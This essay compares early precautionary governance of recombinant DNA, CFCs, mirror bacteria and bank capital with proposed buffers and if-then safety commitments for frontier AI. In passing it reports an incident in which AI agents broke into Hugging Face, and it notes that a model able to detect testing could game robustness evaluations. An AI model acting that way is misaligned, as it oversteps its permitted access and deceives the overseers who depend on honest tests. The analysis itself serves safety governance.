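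The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research in the United States, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory that followed good working practices, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks and showers. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required that fewer than one in 100 million bacteria be able to keep the new DNA alive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required animal tests to confirm this. A laboratory could partly trade one kind of containment for the other. To copy random pieces of monkey or human DNA, which might contain viruses able to infect people, it needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. NIH banned six kinds of experiment, including any that used the gene for botulinum toxin.

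NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grants, but it had no authority over private companies, and bills in Congress to cover them failed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, did not want to leave the matter to scientists. In 1976 it halted the riskier experiments while a board of residents who were not biologists reviewed them. The following year it allowed the experiments to go ahead with some extra safeguards.

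Evidence then began to support looser rules. At a workshop in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that nobody was likely to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a germ that could cause an epidemic. In 1979 researchers reported that bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus had failed to infect mice. NIH first relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

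Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA research, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But even if the danger was never real, the pause was a minor mistake, because it delayed some experiments by only a few months. The guidelines caused longer delays, and some cancer researchers had to wait years to study the genes of tumour viruses with the new methods.

A more serious criticism is that the organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This helped the meeting reach agreement in four days, but it reduced a public question to one of laboratory safety, which molecular biologists could then answer themselves. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, and the historian Susan Wright criticised this narrowing. Wright added that the experts who later judged the research safe had concentrated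 on epidemics and paid less attention to smaller harms, such as illness among laboratory workers. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to engineer more dangerous germs, though a scientific conference could hardly have stopped it.

Scientists also kept most of the control. NIH funded the research it was regulating, and scientists dominated its advisory committee until the health secretary, Joseph Califano, added more outsiders in 1978. The complaint that scientists were regulating themselves has come up again since. *Asilomar Case Summary* cites a Wired article headlined "Climate Hackers want to write their own rules", about a 2010 meeting on engineering the climate, also held at Asilomar. In Berg's favour, nobody outside biology could have raised the alarm as early as he and his colleagues did, and they slowed their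 own work by raising it. Self-regulation was a good way to start quickly, though a poorer way to decide which risks mattered.

### The ozone layer

Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs a month before Berg's letter appeared. Nobody had measured any ozone loss yet, but it had already begun. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* estimates that today's satellites, had they existed then, could have detected the loss by the late 1950s. The paper attributes the first damage to carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that industry used long before CFCs became common.

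Some manufacturers and many shoppers gave up CFC spray cans voluntarily. In March 1978 US regulators banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential products, such as asthma inhalers. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for the banned uses by October or risk fines. Canada, Sweden and Norway also acted against spray cans, while the European Community settled for a 30% cut.

The case for further limits on CFCs then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. As chemists improved their models, the academy lowered its estimate to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984. The EPA shelved its plans for wider limits. Companies went on using CFCs in refrigerators and foam and as solvents, and by the mid-1980s world production was climbing back towards its 1974 level.

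In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third, which none of the models had predicted. The European Environment Agency calls the discovery essentially serendipitous, because the research had another purpose, and "hardly a reassuring reflection" on deliberate monitoring. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

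When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty froze the production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and required cuts of 20% by the mid-1990s and 50% by the end of the decade. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

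Halving production could not have stopped CFCs from building up in the atmosphere. In the mid-1980s, emissions of the most abundant CFC added roughly 6% a year to the amount in the air, and only about 1% a year broke down, so the total grew by about 5% a year. If emissions had been halved, it would still have grown by about 2% a year. Stopping the growth required cutting emissions by about five-sixths.

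The treaty's members tightened it as the evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, added other chemicals to the treaty and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In 1992 they moved the richer countries' deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries followed in 2010. By November 2026 the members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. That month they agreed to give the fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, a little over half of it new money.

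The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last so long. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) gives the 2022 scientific assessment's estimates that ozone will return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment may change these dates, and its full text is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). A single bad year is weak evidence about the trend. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of wind around Antarctica. One NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

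The treaty exempted ozone-depleting chemicals used as *feedstocks*, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that governments had assumed only 0.5% would leak. The figure is now about 3.6%, and feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from the study. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. The 2022 assessment gave a date of 2040, which must rest on a different measure, so the length of the delay is more informative than the year.

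### Substitutes and producers

The 1978 ban came about largely because companies had substitutes. They could fill most spray cans with cheap hydrocarbon gases or sell pumps instead, so few people would miss what was banned. Hydrocarbons burn easily, but manufacturers could manage that risk.

In 1987, good substitutes for the CFCs used in refrigerators and electronics were not yet on sale. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because it saw no market for a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal. It resumed the work when international limits became likely. The first restriction was easy because substitutes already existed, but more were developed only once further restrictions were expected, so a government that waits for an alternative before it regulates may wait a long time.

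A couple of dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators knew whom they had to persuade, and officials could count production at the factory instead of inspecting every refrigerator. But large producers can also obstruct an agreement, and British and French manufacturers lobbied against deep cuts. DuPont came to support international limits partly because American companies, already under pressure at home, did not want foreign rivals to escape them. In 1974 it had promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed they were harmful, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough. It announced its phase-out only in March 1988, after scientists had found that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too.

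The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States tens of billions of dollars and bring trillions in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the threshold rule, those figures would have justified the treaty even if the ozone theory had only a one in a hundred chance of being right.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would be built from the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down.

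In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria that could live and reproduce. They feared the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognize the bacteria, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Immune defences depend heavily on molecules that fit together by shape. For the same reason, the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria would probably be less effective against mirror ones. The evidence comes from experiments on mirror molecules and reasoning from known biology. The 38 scientists thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away.

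The first measure was again voluntary. Some of the authors had worked towards mirror life themselves and stopped. They called for a moratorium on creating mirror bacteria, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they believed nobody else was still trying to make them. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes an earlier case in which researchers making flu viruses more transmissible paused their work, and the US government later introduced rules for such research.

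During 2025, scientists discussed mirror life at conferences in Paris and Manchester and at the US National Academies. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work. None of these steps could stop a scientist with other funding. In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a route to stronger government action. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to start on legislation and treaties alongside quicker measures, because laws and treaties take so long. They treat defences against mirror bacteria as a limited fallback.

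John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* that nearly everyone considers making a mirror bacterium "a very, very bad idea", but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving difficult. The main dispute is about how early in the research to stop. For example, drug developers could use a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that makes mirror proteins, to produce medicines, but building one would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes scientists preparing to discuss where to draw such "red lines" and points to an article in *Nature* by Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes. Zhu argues for separating research on mirror molecules from the creation of mirror organisms, which he considers a distant prospect.

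The size of the danger is also uncertain. Most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it might starve. The Biologist replies that a lack of predators might let mirror bacteria spread even with little food, and that somebody could engineer them to eat ordinary nutrients. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, but they could not test all of it without making the organism. That strengthens the case for stopping before anyone makes one, but it is a weaker argument against research on single molecules, which cannot reproduce.

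### Conditions that favour early action

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | CFCs, 1978 to 1987 | Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small research community | A couple of dozen main producers, but many users | A few laboratories with the necessary skills | A few leading companies, with others following |
| Ease of verification | Low, though scientists publish their work | High, because air samples reveal emissions | Low, because the work fits in a small laboratory | Mixed: data centres are hard to hide, but not what runs in them |
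| Cost of stopping | Some delayed experiments | Low for spray cans, billions of dollars for the rest | Very low, unless limits extend to useful molecules | Very high for a general halt, lower for narrow limits |
| Substitutes | Weakened bacteria and other experiments | Ready for spray cans, developed later for other uses | Mirror molecules that chemists make without living cells | Older or specialised models, for some tasks |

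All the early measures restricted things that people could give up with little loss. Berg's letter did not apply to most of biology, nor the 1978 ban to refrigerators. Mirror bacteria are the easiest to give up because no company sells them and no patient depends on them. Easy verification was less important at the start. Nobody could inspect laboratories in 1974, but few scientists had much to gain by cheating for seven months. Verification became essential once the restrictions were expensive. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan later pointed to eastern China as a major source, and the emissions then fell. The monitoring system still has gaps, and in November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on arrangements for new stations.

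These conditions make early action easier but don't guarantee it. Leaded petrol also had few producers and a workable substitute, yet US regulators took half a century to restrict it. One difference is that the makers of leaded petrol controlled the research on it, whereas independent scientists studied CFCs. The warnings about recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria came from the people who understood the technology best.

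Frontier AI meets some of the conditions. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and some of the people who build them have warned about the dangers, as Berg did. But the number of actors may grow. DeepSeek's cheap training run showed how quickly a rival can approach the frontier, and anyone can copy a model once its weights are public. Verification is also harder than for CFCs. An inspector could measure a data centre's electricity use without learning what a model inside it can do, and no test comparable to air sampling would detect a dangerous model in use elsewhere.

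The largest difference between the 1974 pause in biology and a pause in AI development is how much those who stop stand to lose. A biologist who followed that pause lost a few months, as did every competitor. An AI company that stops alone may lose customers and investors, although some companies have briefly paused their own training. Customers who want greater capability also have no substitute for a more capable model.

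Narrow limits on AI are more realistic than a general halt. Developers could postpone particular experiments, as biologists did in 1974, or withhold the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon while still selling access to it with safeguards. These limits would be much less burdensome and could start before anyone had settled how dangerous AI is overall. But AI is already a large industry, so stronger limits would face problems more like those of the 1987 Montreal Protocol than those of the biologists' pause. Governments would need to get the main competitors to join at the same time and find some way to check what they were doing.

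## Rules designed to be revised

The countries in the Montreal Protocol tightened it several times as scientists learned more about the ozone layer. *Adaptive regulation* means planning for that kind of revision when writing a rule. Agencies more often compare a rule's costs and benefits once, before they issue it. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, points out that this analysis can at best fit the rule to the facts at the time. Later the science advances and safer technology becomes cheaper, but agencies may leave the old rule alone because they have other priorities, regulated companies put pressure on them, and doing nothing is easier.

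### The parts of an adaptive rule

The International Risk Governance Council's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015) gives two requirements for this kind of regulation. Policymakers must commit early to re-examining the rule at intervals, and they must plan how to collect the evidence for doing so.

In practice this takes six parts. Take the waterproof coating that tested positive for poison once. The regulator banned it in raincoats but allowed it in firefighters' suits, which have no good substitute. An adaptive version of that decision might look like this:

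| Part | Purpose | Coating example |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional rule | Limits the danger for now | Ban the coating in raincoats and allow it in suits |
| Indicators | Show whether the danger is real or growing | A second, independent laboratory test |
| Triggers | Tie particular results to particular changes | A positive result extends the ban to suits; a negative one lifts the ban on raincoats |
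| Review body | Judges the evidence | Scientists who work for neither the manufacturers nor the regulator |
| Deadline | Forces a review even if no trigger has fired | Two years |
| Power to tighten or relax | Lets someone act on the review | The regulator can do either without a new law |

The triggers come from the threshold rule. A second positive test would make poison likely enough to justify a ban on suits, and a negative one would make it too unlikely to justify the ban on raincoats. The regulator can work this out before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder for either industry to demand a different standard afterwards.

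The regulator must also decide what happens if nobody has done the second test by the deadline. Raincoat makers would gain by delaying the test if the raincoat ban then lapsed, but would have a reason to pay for the test if the ban continued. The makers of firefighters' suits would still prefer no test, because a bad result would lead to an expensive ban, so the regulator would do better to order the test itself.

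Three other ways of changing rules lack some of these parts. An *ad hoc amendment* changes a rule in response to pressure from an event such as a disaster or a lawsuit, and nobody has arranged to collect evidence beforehand. A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. That forces a decision but supplies no evidence for it, and a useful law may lapse because the legislature is busy. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a few companies run trials under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. This produces evidence, but nobody has to change the general rule as a result.

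More than half of the Netherlands is at risk of flooding. According to a study that IRGC quotes, the Dutch adapted their flood defences in unplanned steps after 1953, then began in the mid-1990s to research the risks and revise their rules for dykes at regular intervals.

### How often US regulators plan to revise

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US federal programmes that both committed to re-examining an existing rule from scratch and systematically gathered new evidence relevant to it. They collected 32 reported initiatives from a survey of agencies' past reviews and from lawyers and officials, and 28 of these covered the environment, health or safety.

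Only five of the 32 qualified. McCray and colleagues dropped more than half because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the plan, or because the plan affected only minor requirements. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of the promised reviews had happened. Some other programmes changed rules without learning anything new, and some learned without changing any rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule.

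The five initiatives that qualified dealt with air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The initiatives were not a random sample, so the survey cannot show what share of all US rules are adaptive. That share is probably far below five in 32, since people would not have nominated a rule without a promised review.

The US air pollution programme has the most developed system for revising its rules. Congress requires the EPA to review its standards for six pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the research on a pollutant, outside scientists check the summary, and other officials decide whether to change the standard. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, it has tightened some standards and relaxed others.

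The reviews also changed what the EPA measured. Its early standard for airborne particles covered visible smoke. When studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. Congress funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that a scheduled review gives scientists and funders a reason to study a question that a permanent rule would seem to have settled. By contrast, no scheduled decision depended on the further research into leaded petrol that the Surgeon General's committee requested, and the government never did that research.

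All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who set the rules. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics had accused the regulator, among others, of resisting the board's advice. The board has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the authorities have adopted more than 80% of them.

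McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted planned revision of its own rules. Officials had some legitimate reasons to be reluctant. Companies may resist complying with a rule that might soon disappear, an agency that changes its mind can look weak, and re-examining old rules takes money away from writing new ones.

Other evidence on whether scheduled reviews change rules is mixed. GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, found in 2007 that mandatory reviews most often led to no change, and that agencies acted more often after reviews they had chosen to do. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014) examined reviews under presidential orders, for which 22 agencies had planned more than 650 analyses. But almost all the completed analyses led to a changed rule or some other action.

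Voluntary reviews do not necessarily work better. An agency that chooses which rules to review will probably pick ones it already wants to change and skip those it least wants to reopen. A review that changes nothing can still be useful if it confirms that the rule works. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules. They attribute the slow progress partly to a mismatch between the goals of the reviews and the institutions that carry them out.

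### A trigger for bank capital

Bank regulators have a trigger defined by an exact formula. A bank's *capital* is roughly the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose money. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a *countercyclical capital buffer*. Banks build up extra capital when lending is growing dangerously fast, and regulators let them use it when trouble comes.

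The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) bases the trigger on the *credit-to-GDP gap*. Regulators add up the debts of households and non-financial businesses, divide by the country's annual output (GDP), and compare the result with its long-term trend:

gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − trend

They calculate the trend with a statistical filter that smooths out short-term movements and uses only data up to that date. When the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide sets the buffer at zero. At 10 points or more, it sets the buffer at 2.5% of the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are. In between, the formula is:

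buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 therefore gives 1.25%. For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is £1.25 billion of extra capital. The committee's figures for Britain show how the guide would have worked before the crisis, had it existed:

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Guide buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2003 | 120.2 | 120.4 | −0.2 | 0% |
| Third quarter of 2004 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
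| First quarter of 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| Third quarter of 2006 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2009 | 170.7 | 149.7 | 21.0 | 2.5% |

Regulators give banks up to a year's notice of an increase in the buffer. If British regulators had followed the guide and given a full year's notice, about half the maximum buffer would have applied by early 2007 and all of it by the third quarter, just as the crisis began.

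The last row of the table shows why regulators do not follow the formula automatically. In 2009 the formula would still have set the buffer at its maximum, although British banks were in the middle of a crisis and needed to use their capital. The gap can also widen when GDP falls, even if nobody has borrowed more. The Basel Committee therefore expects regulators to look at other evidence, such as property prices, and to explain their decisions. EU law takes the same approach, under the name "guided discretion" (Kalatie, Laakkonen and Tölö, 2015).

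Drehmann (2013), in *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, tested the gap on 33 crises in 39 economies. He counted a warning as correct if a crisis began within three years. The false-warning rates below follow from the ratios he reports:

| Gap needed for a warning | Crises predicted | Rate of false warnings when no crisis followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 91% | 44% |
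| 6 points | 82% | 27% |
| 10 points | 70% | 15% |

A higher threshold produces fewer false warnings but misses more crises. The 10-point threshold also missed more crises when Drehmann counted only lending by banks, predicting 48% of them instead of 70%.

Some of these errors are less serious than they look. A warning five years before a crisis counts as false, though a regulator could have used it. Germany had a large gap around 2000 and no crisis, but its banks came under enough strain to need the extra capital. Other errors are real failures. In the year before Germany's 2007 crisis the gap averaged about −11, so the guide would have set the buffer at zero. German banks lost money mainly on investments in the United States and Ireland, which a measure of German borrowing could not detect.

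Researchers still disagree about the formula. In *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, Kauko and Tölö (2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the trend should follow recent changes much more closely than Basel's does. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many criticisms of the gap but defends it as a robust single indicator, and says some critics misunderstand its role as a guide.

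Regulators can partly make up for missed warnings by keeping banks' capital buffers above zero in ordinary times, which the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) allows. They can then release the buffers after a shock that the credit-to-GDP gap did not predict.

### Mehta's buffers for frontier AI

In July 2026, Mehta proposed a similar system for AI models that companies use internally. Instead of holding more capital, a company with a riskier model would have to do more testing and accept tighter restrictions on its use. Three measures would determine how much:

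- *Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by a score for the model's autonomy and another for its reach, meaning how many people and systems it can affect. Both scores run from 0 to 1.
- *Cumulative red-team hours* counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access.
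- The *alignment robustness score*, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives a compute-at-risk of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But its developer has disclosed only some of what the model can access, so the scores could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Mehta uses these higher scores so that withholding information raises a model's compute-at-risk.

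| Measure | Invented model | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier |
| Cumulative red-team hours | 588, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Alignment robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Too unreliable |

The company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from adding code to a shared software system, and give it no new users or tools until independent testers had examined it.

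A *capability surge index* would be the industry-wide counterpart of the credit-to-GDP gap. It would track how fast the leading companies' combined compute-at-risk was rising, along with benchmark results and models that had crossed a danger threshold. When the index rose quickly, officials would consider stricter requirements for every leading company and publish their reasons. They could relax the requirements when progress slowed. If one model crossed a threshold announced in advance, its controls could tighten at once.

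The index's main component has a weakness because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If every company doubled the autonomy and reach of its models, the scores would stay the same, and so would total compute-at-risk, which is meant to detect an industry-wide build-up. The benchmark results might reveal the surge, but scoring autonomy and reach on fixed scales would make the total rise too.

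Mehta himself lists several places where the comparison with banking fails:

- Auditors can check a bank's accounts, but no accounting rule says how capable a model is.
- Investors and other banks reprice a bank's risk every day, and nothing similar happens for an AI company.
- Lending booms last for years, whereas AI can change within weeks or months, which leaves officials little time to think.
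- A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent way to rescue the situation if a dangerous AI system spreads.

In a banking crisis, regulators release the buffer immediately so that banks can keep lending. In an AI emergency, they would instead need to tighten restrictions immediately, a step for which banks get up to a year's notice.

Nobody has tested Mehta's system, and all its thresholds are illustrations. The Basel Committee could check its thresholds of 2 and 10 against 24 past banking crises, but AI has no comparable record. Mehta acknowledges the objection that precise-looking ratios could give false reassurance. He would calibrate the measures in exercises, such as a simulated attack on a company's training process, before anyone relied on them.

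### How adaptive rules fail

An indicator becomes less reliable once companies can gain by changing it. Banks have chosen favourable assumptions in their own risk models so that they could hold less capital. The Basel Committee now requires a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta suggests similar protections, including standard scoring tables, outside audits, and publishing both the company's figures and the standard ones.

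Those protections would not solve every problem. In Mehta's example, an hour of testing by the company's own staff counts as 0.3 hours, so the company could make up the missing 412 hours with about 1,370 more hours of its own testing, without letting in any new outside testers. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which would help, but a minimum number of independent hours would be simpler. A model that detects when it is being tested could also get a high robustness score, even if no one at the company cheated.

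The six unconfirmed promises in the US survey suggest that some reviews also never happen. A deadline that outsiders can enforce in court helps, because such a deadline eventually made the EPA start its late reviews. Reliable funding matters too. Scientists used to review human nutrition standards about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995 they had to find sponsors for each review. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends reviewing the rules for AI in government every three or six months. A regulator that struggles to complete a review in five years would need many more staff or much narrower reviews to meet that schedule.

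The power to relax a rule gives companies something to lobby for. Among other measures, Mehta proposes disclosing officials' private meetings with companies and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. But Mehta also argues that requirements that visibly ease during quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government than those that can only get stricter.

Even evidence reported honestly can lead officials to relax a rule too soon. By 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to a fraction of the 1979 figure. A trigger based on that estimate would have called for looser limits on CFCs a year before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. A safer trigger would have required reassuring measurements from the atmosphere as well as a lower forecast.

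Finally, companies find it hard to plan around rules that may change. McCray and colleagues suggest that some would rather have a bad rule that stays the same than a rule that keeps changing. IRGC accepts that frequent revision could discourage investment, but argues that scheduled changes are easier to plan for than an outdated rule that lasts until a crisis forces an abrupt overhaul.

Banks get both a published formula and advance notice, but a year's notice would be too long for frontier AI. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete would grow about tenfold in a year. Regulators could instead publish the restrictions that each trigger would impose. A company would not know when a trigger might be reached, but it could build the necessary controls beforehand and apply them within days.

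## Warning thresholds and pauses at AI companies

AI companies have already published *if-then commitments* for their own models, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model shows a stated capability. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first policy based on it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies.

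### The parts of an if-then commitment

A complete commitment has five parts. Suppose a company fears that its model could help someone make a biological weapon:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Feared outcome | Someone uses the model's help to make and release a dangerous virus |
| Capability threshold | The model can give substantial help to a person with only basic scientific training |
| Test | Novices plan the work with and without the model, and experts score the plans |
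| Required safeguard | Filters that block dangerous answers, and security that stops thieves copying the model |
| Consequence | The company withholds the model, or stops developing it, until the safeguards work |

Many policies also include a schedule for the tests, according to METR. The schedule matters because a model in training could cross the threshold between two tests. A company can allow for this by setting a warning score below the threshold. If a model's score can rise by 10 points between tests and the threshold is 60, the company should have its safeguards ready by the time the score reaches 50.

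A vague threshold lets people argue about whether a model has crossed it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some safety experts suspected the model had reached the level OpenAI calls Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition refers to attacks on unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". One expert told Fortune (2026) that the flaws in the Hugging Face case might not be severe enough to count. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident and would publish what it learned.

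### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The three companies worry about similar dangers but have made different promises about what they will do if a safeguard is not ready.

| | Anthropic (version 3, February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
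| Feared outcomes | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, automated AI research, models that undermine human control |
| Thresholds | Capability levels for particular dangers | High and Critical | "Critical capability levels" |
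| Tests | Evaluations, with regular public risk reports | Evaluations, which an internal advisory group reviews | "Early warning" evaluations, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring and protection against theft | Needed for release at High, and during development too at Critical | Protection against theft, and a safety case |
| If they are missing | No automatic stop, but a delay in some circumstances | No release at High; no development without them at Critical | No general release until the company accepts the safety case |

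A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

All three companies judge their own compliance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its recommendations. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it has promised to publicly announce any such change.

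In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers released models, but it covers models OpenAI uses internally only in some cases. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype, so the older, voluntary framework is still important.

### Anthropic replaces its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3 of its policy replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals and issues a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

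Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026) that Anthropic would still delay a model if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The company gave three main reasons for the change:

- Its tests often gave unclear results, so it could not show that a model was either dangerous or safe.
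- Governments had been slower than it had hoped to impose similar rules on everyone.
- A single company could not provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that would defeat a determined foreign state.

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to study the most advanced models and make them safer.

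The third reason is the best, because a company should not promise what it cannot do. The first is weaker, because precautionary rules are meant for unclear results, and Anthropic had already handled such results well in 2025 by applying safeguards when it could not rule out a danger. The argument about rivals has some force, but it also applied in 2023. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition made it more expensive to keep.

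The new condition could also fail if other companies copied it. If two companies each believed that the other was ahead, neither would have to delay.

Chris Painter of METR told Perrigo that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. NASA's engineers accepted damage to the shuttle's O-rings in a similar way, one flight at a time. Regular risk reports could guard against this if each compared the danger with both the original standard and the previous report.

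Anthropic maintains that its commitment to developing AI safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The biological safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. They were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this danger for its earlier models but could not rule it out for Opus 4, although it had not established that Opus 4 could give such help.

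One reason was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic responded by adding filters that check conversations and block help with such weapons, and by strengthening its defences against theft of the model's weights. The filters covered a narrow range of subjects, so most customers gave up little.

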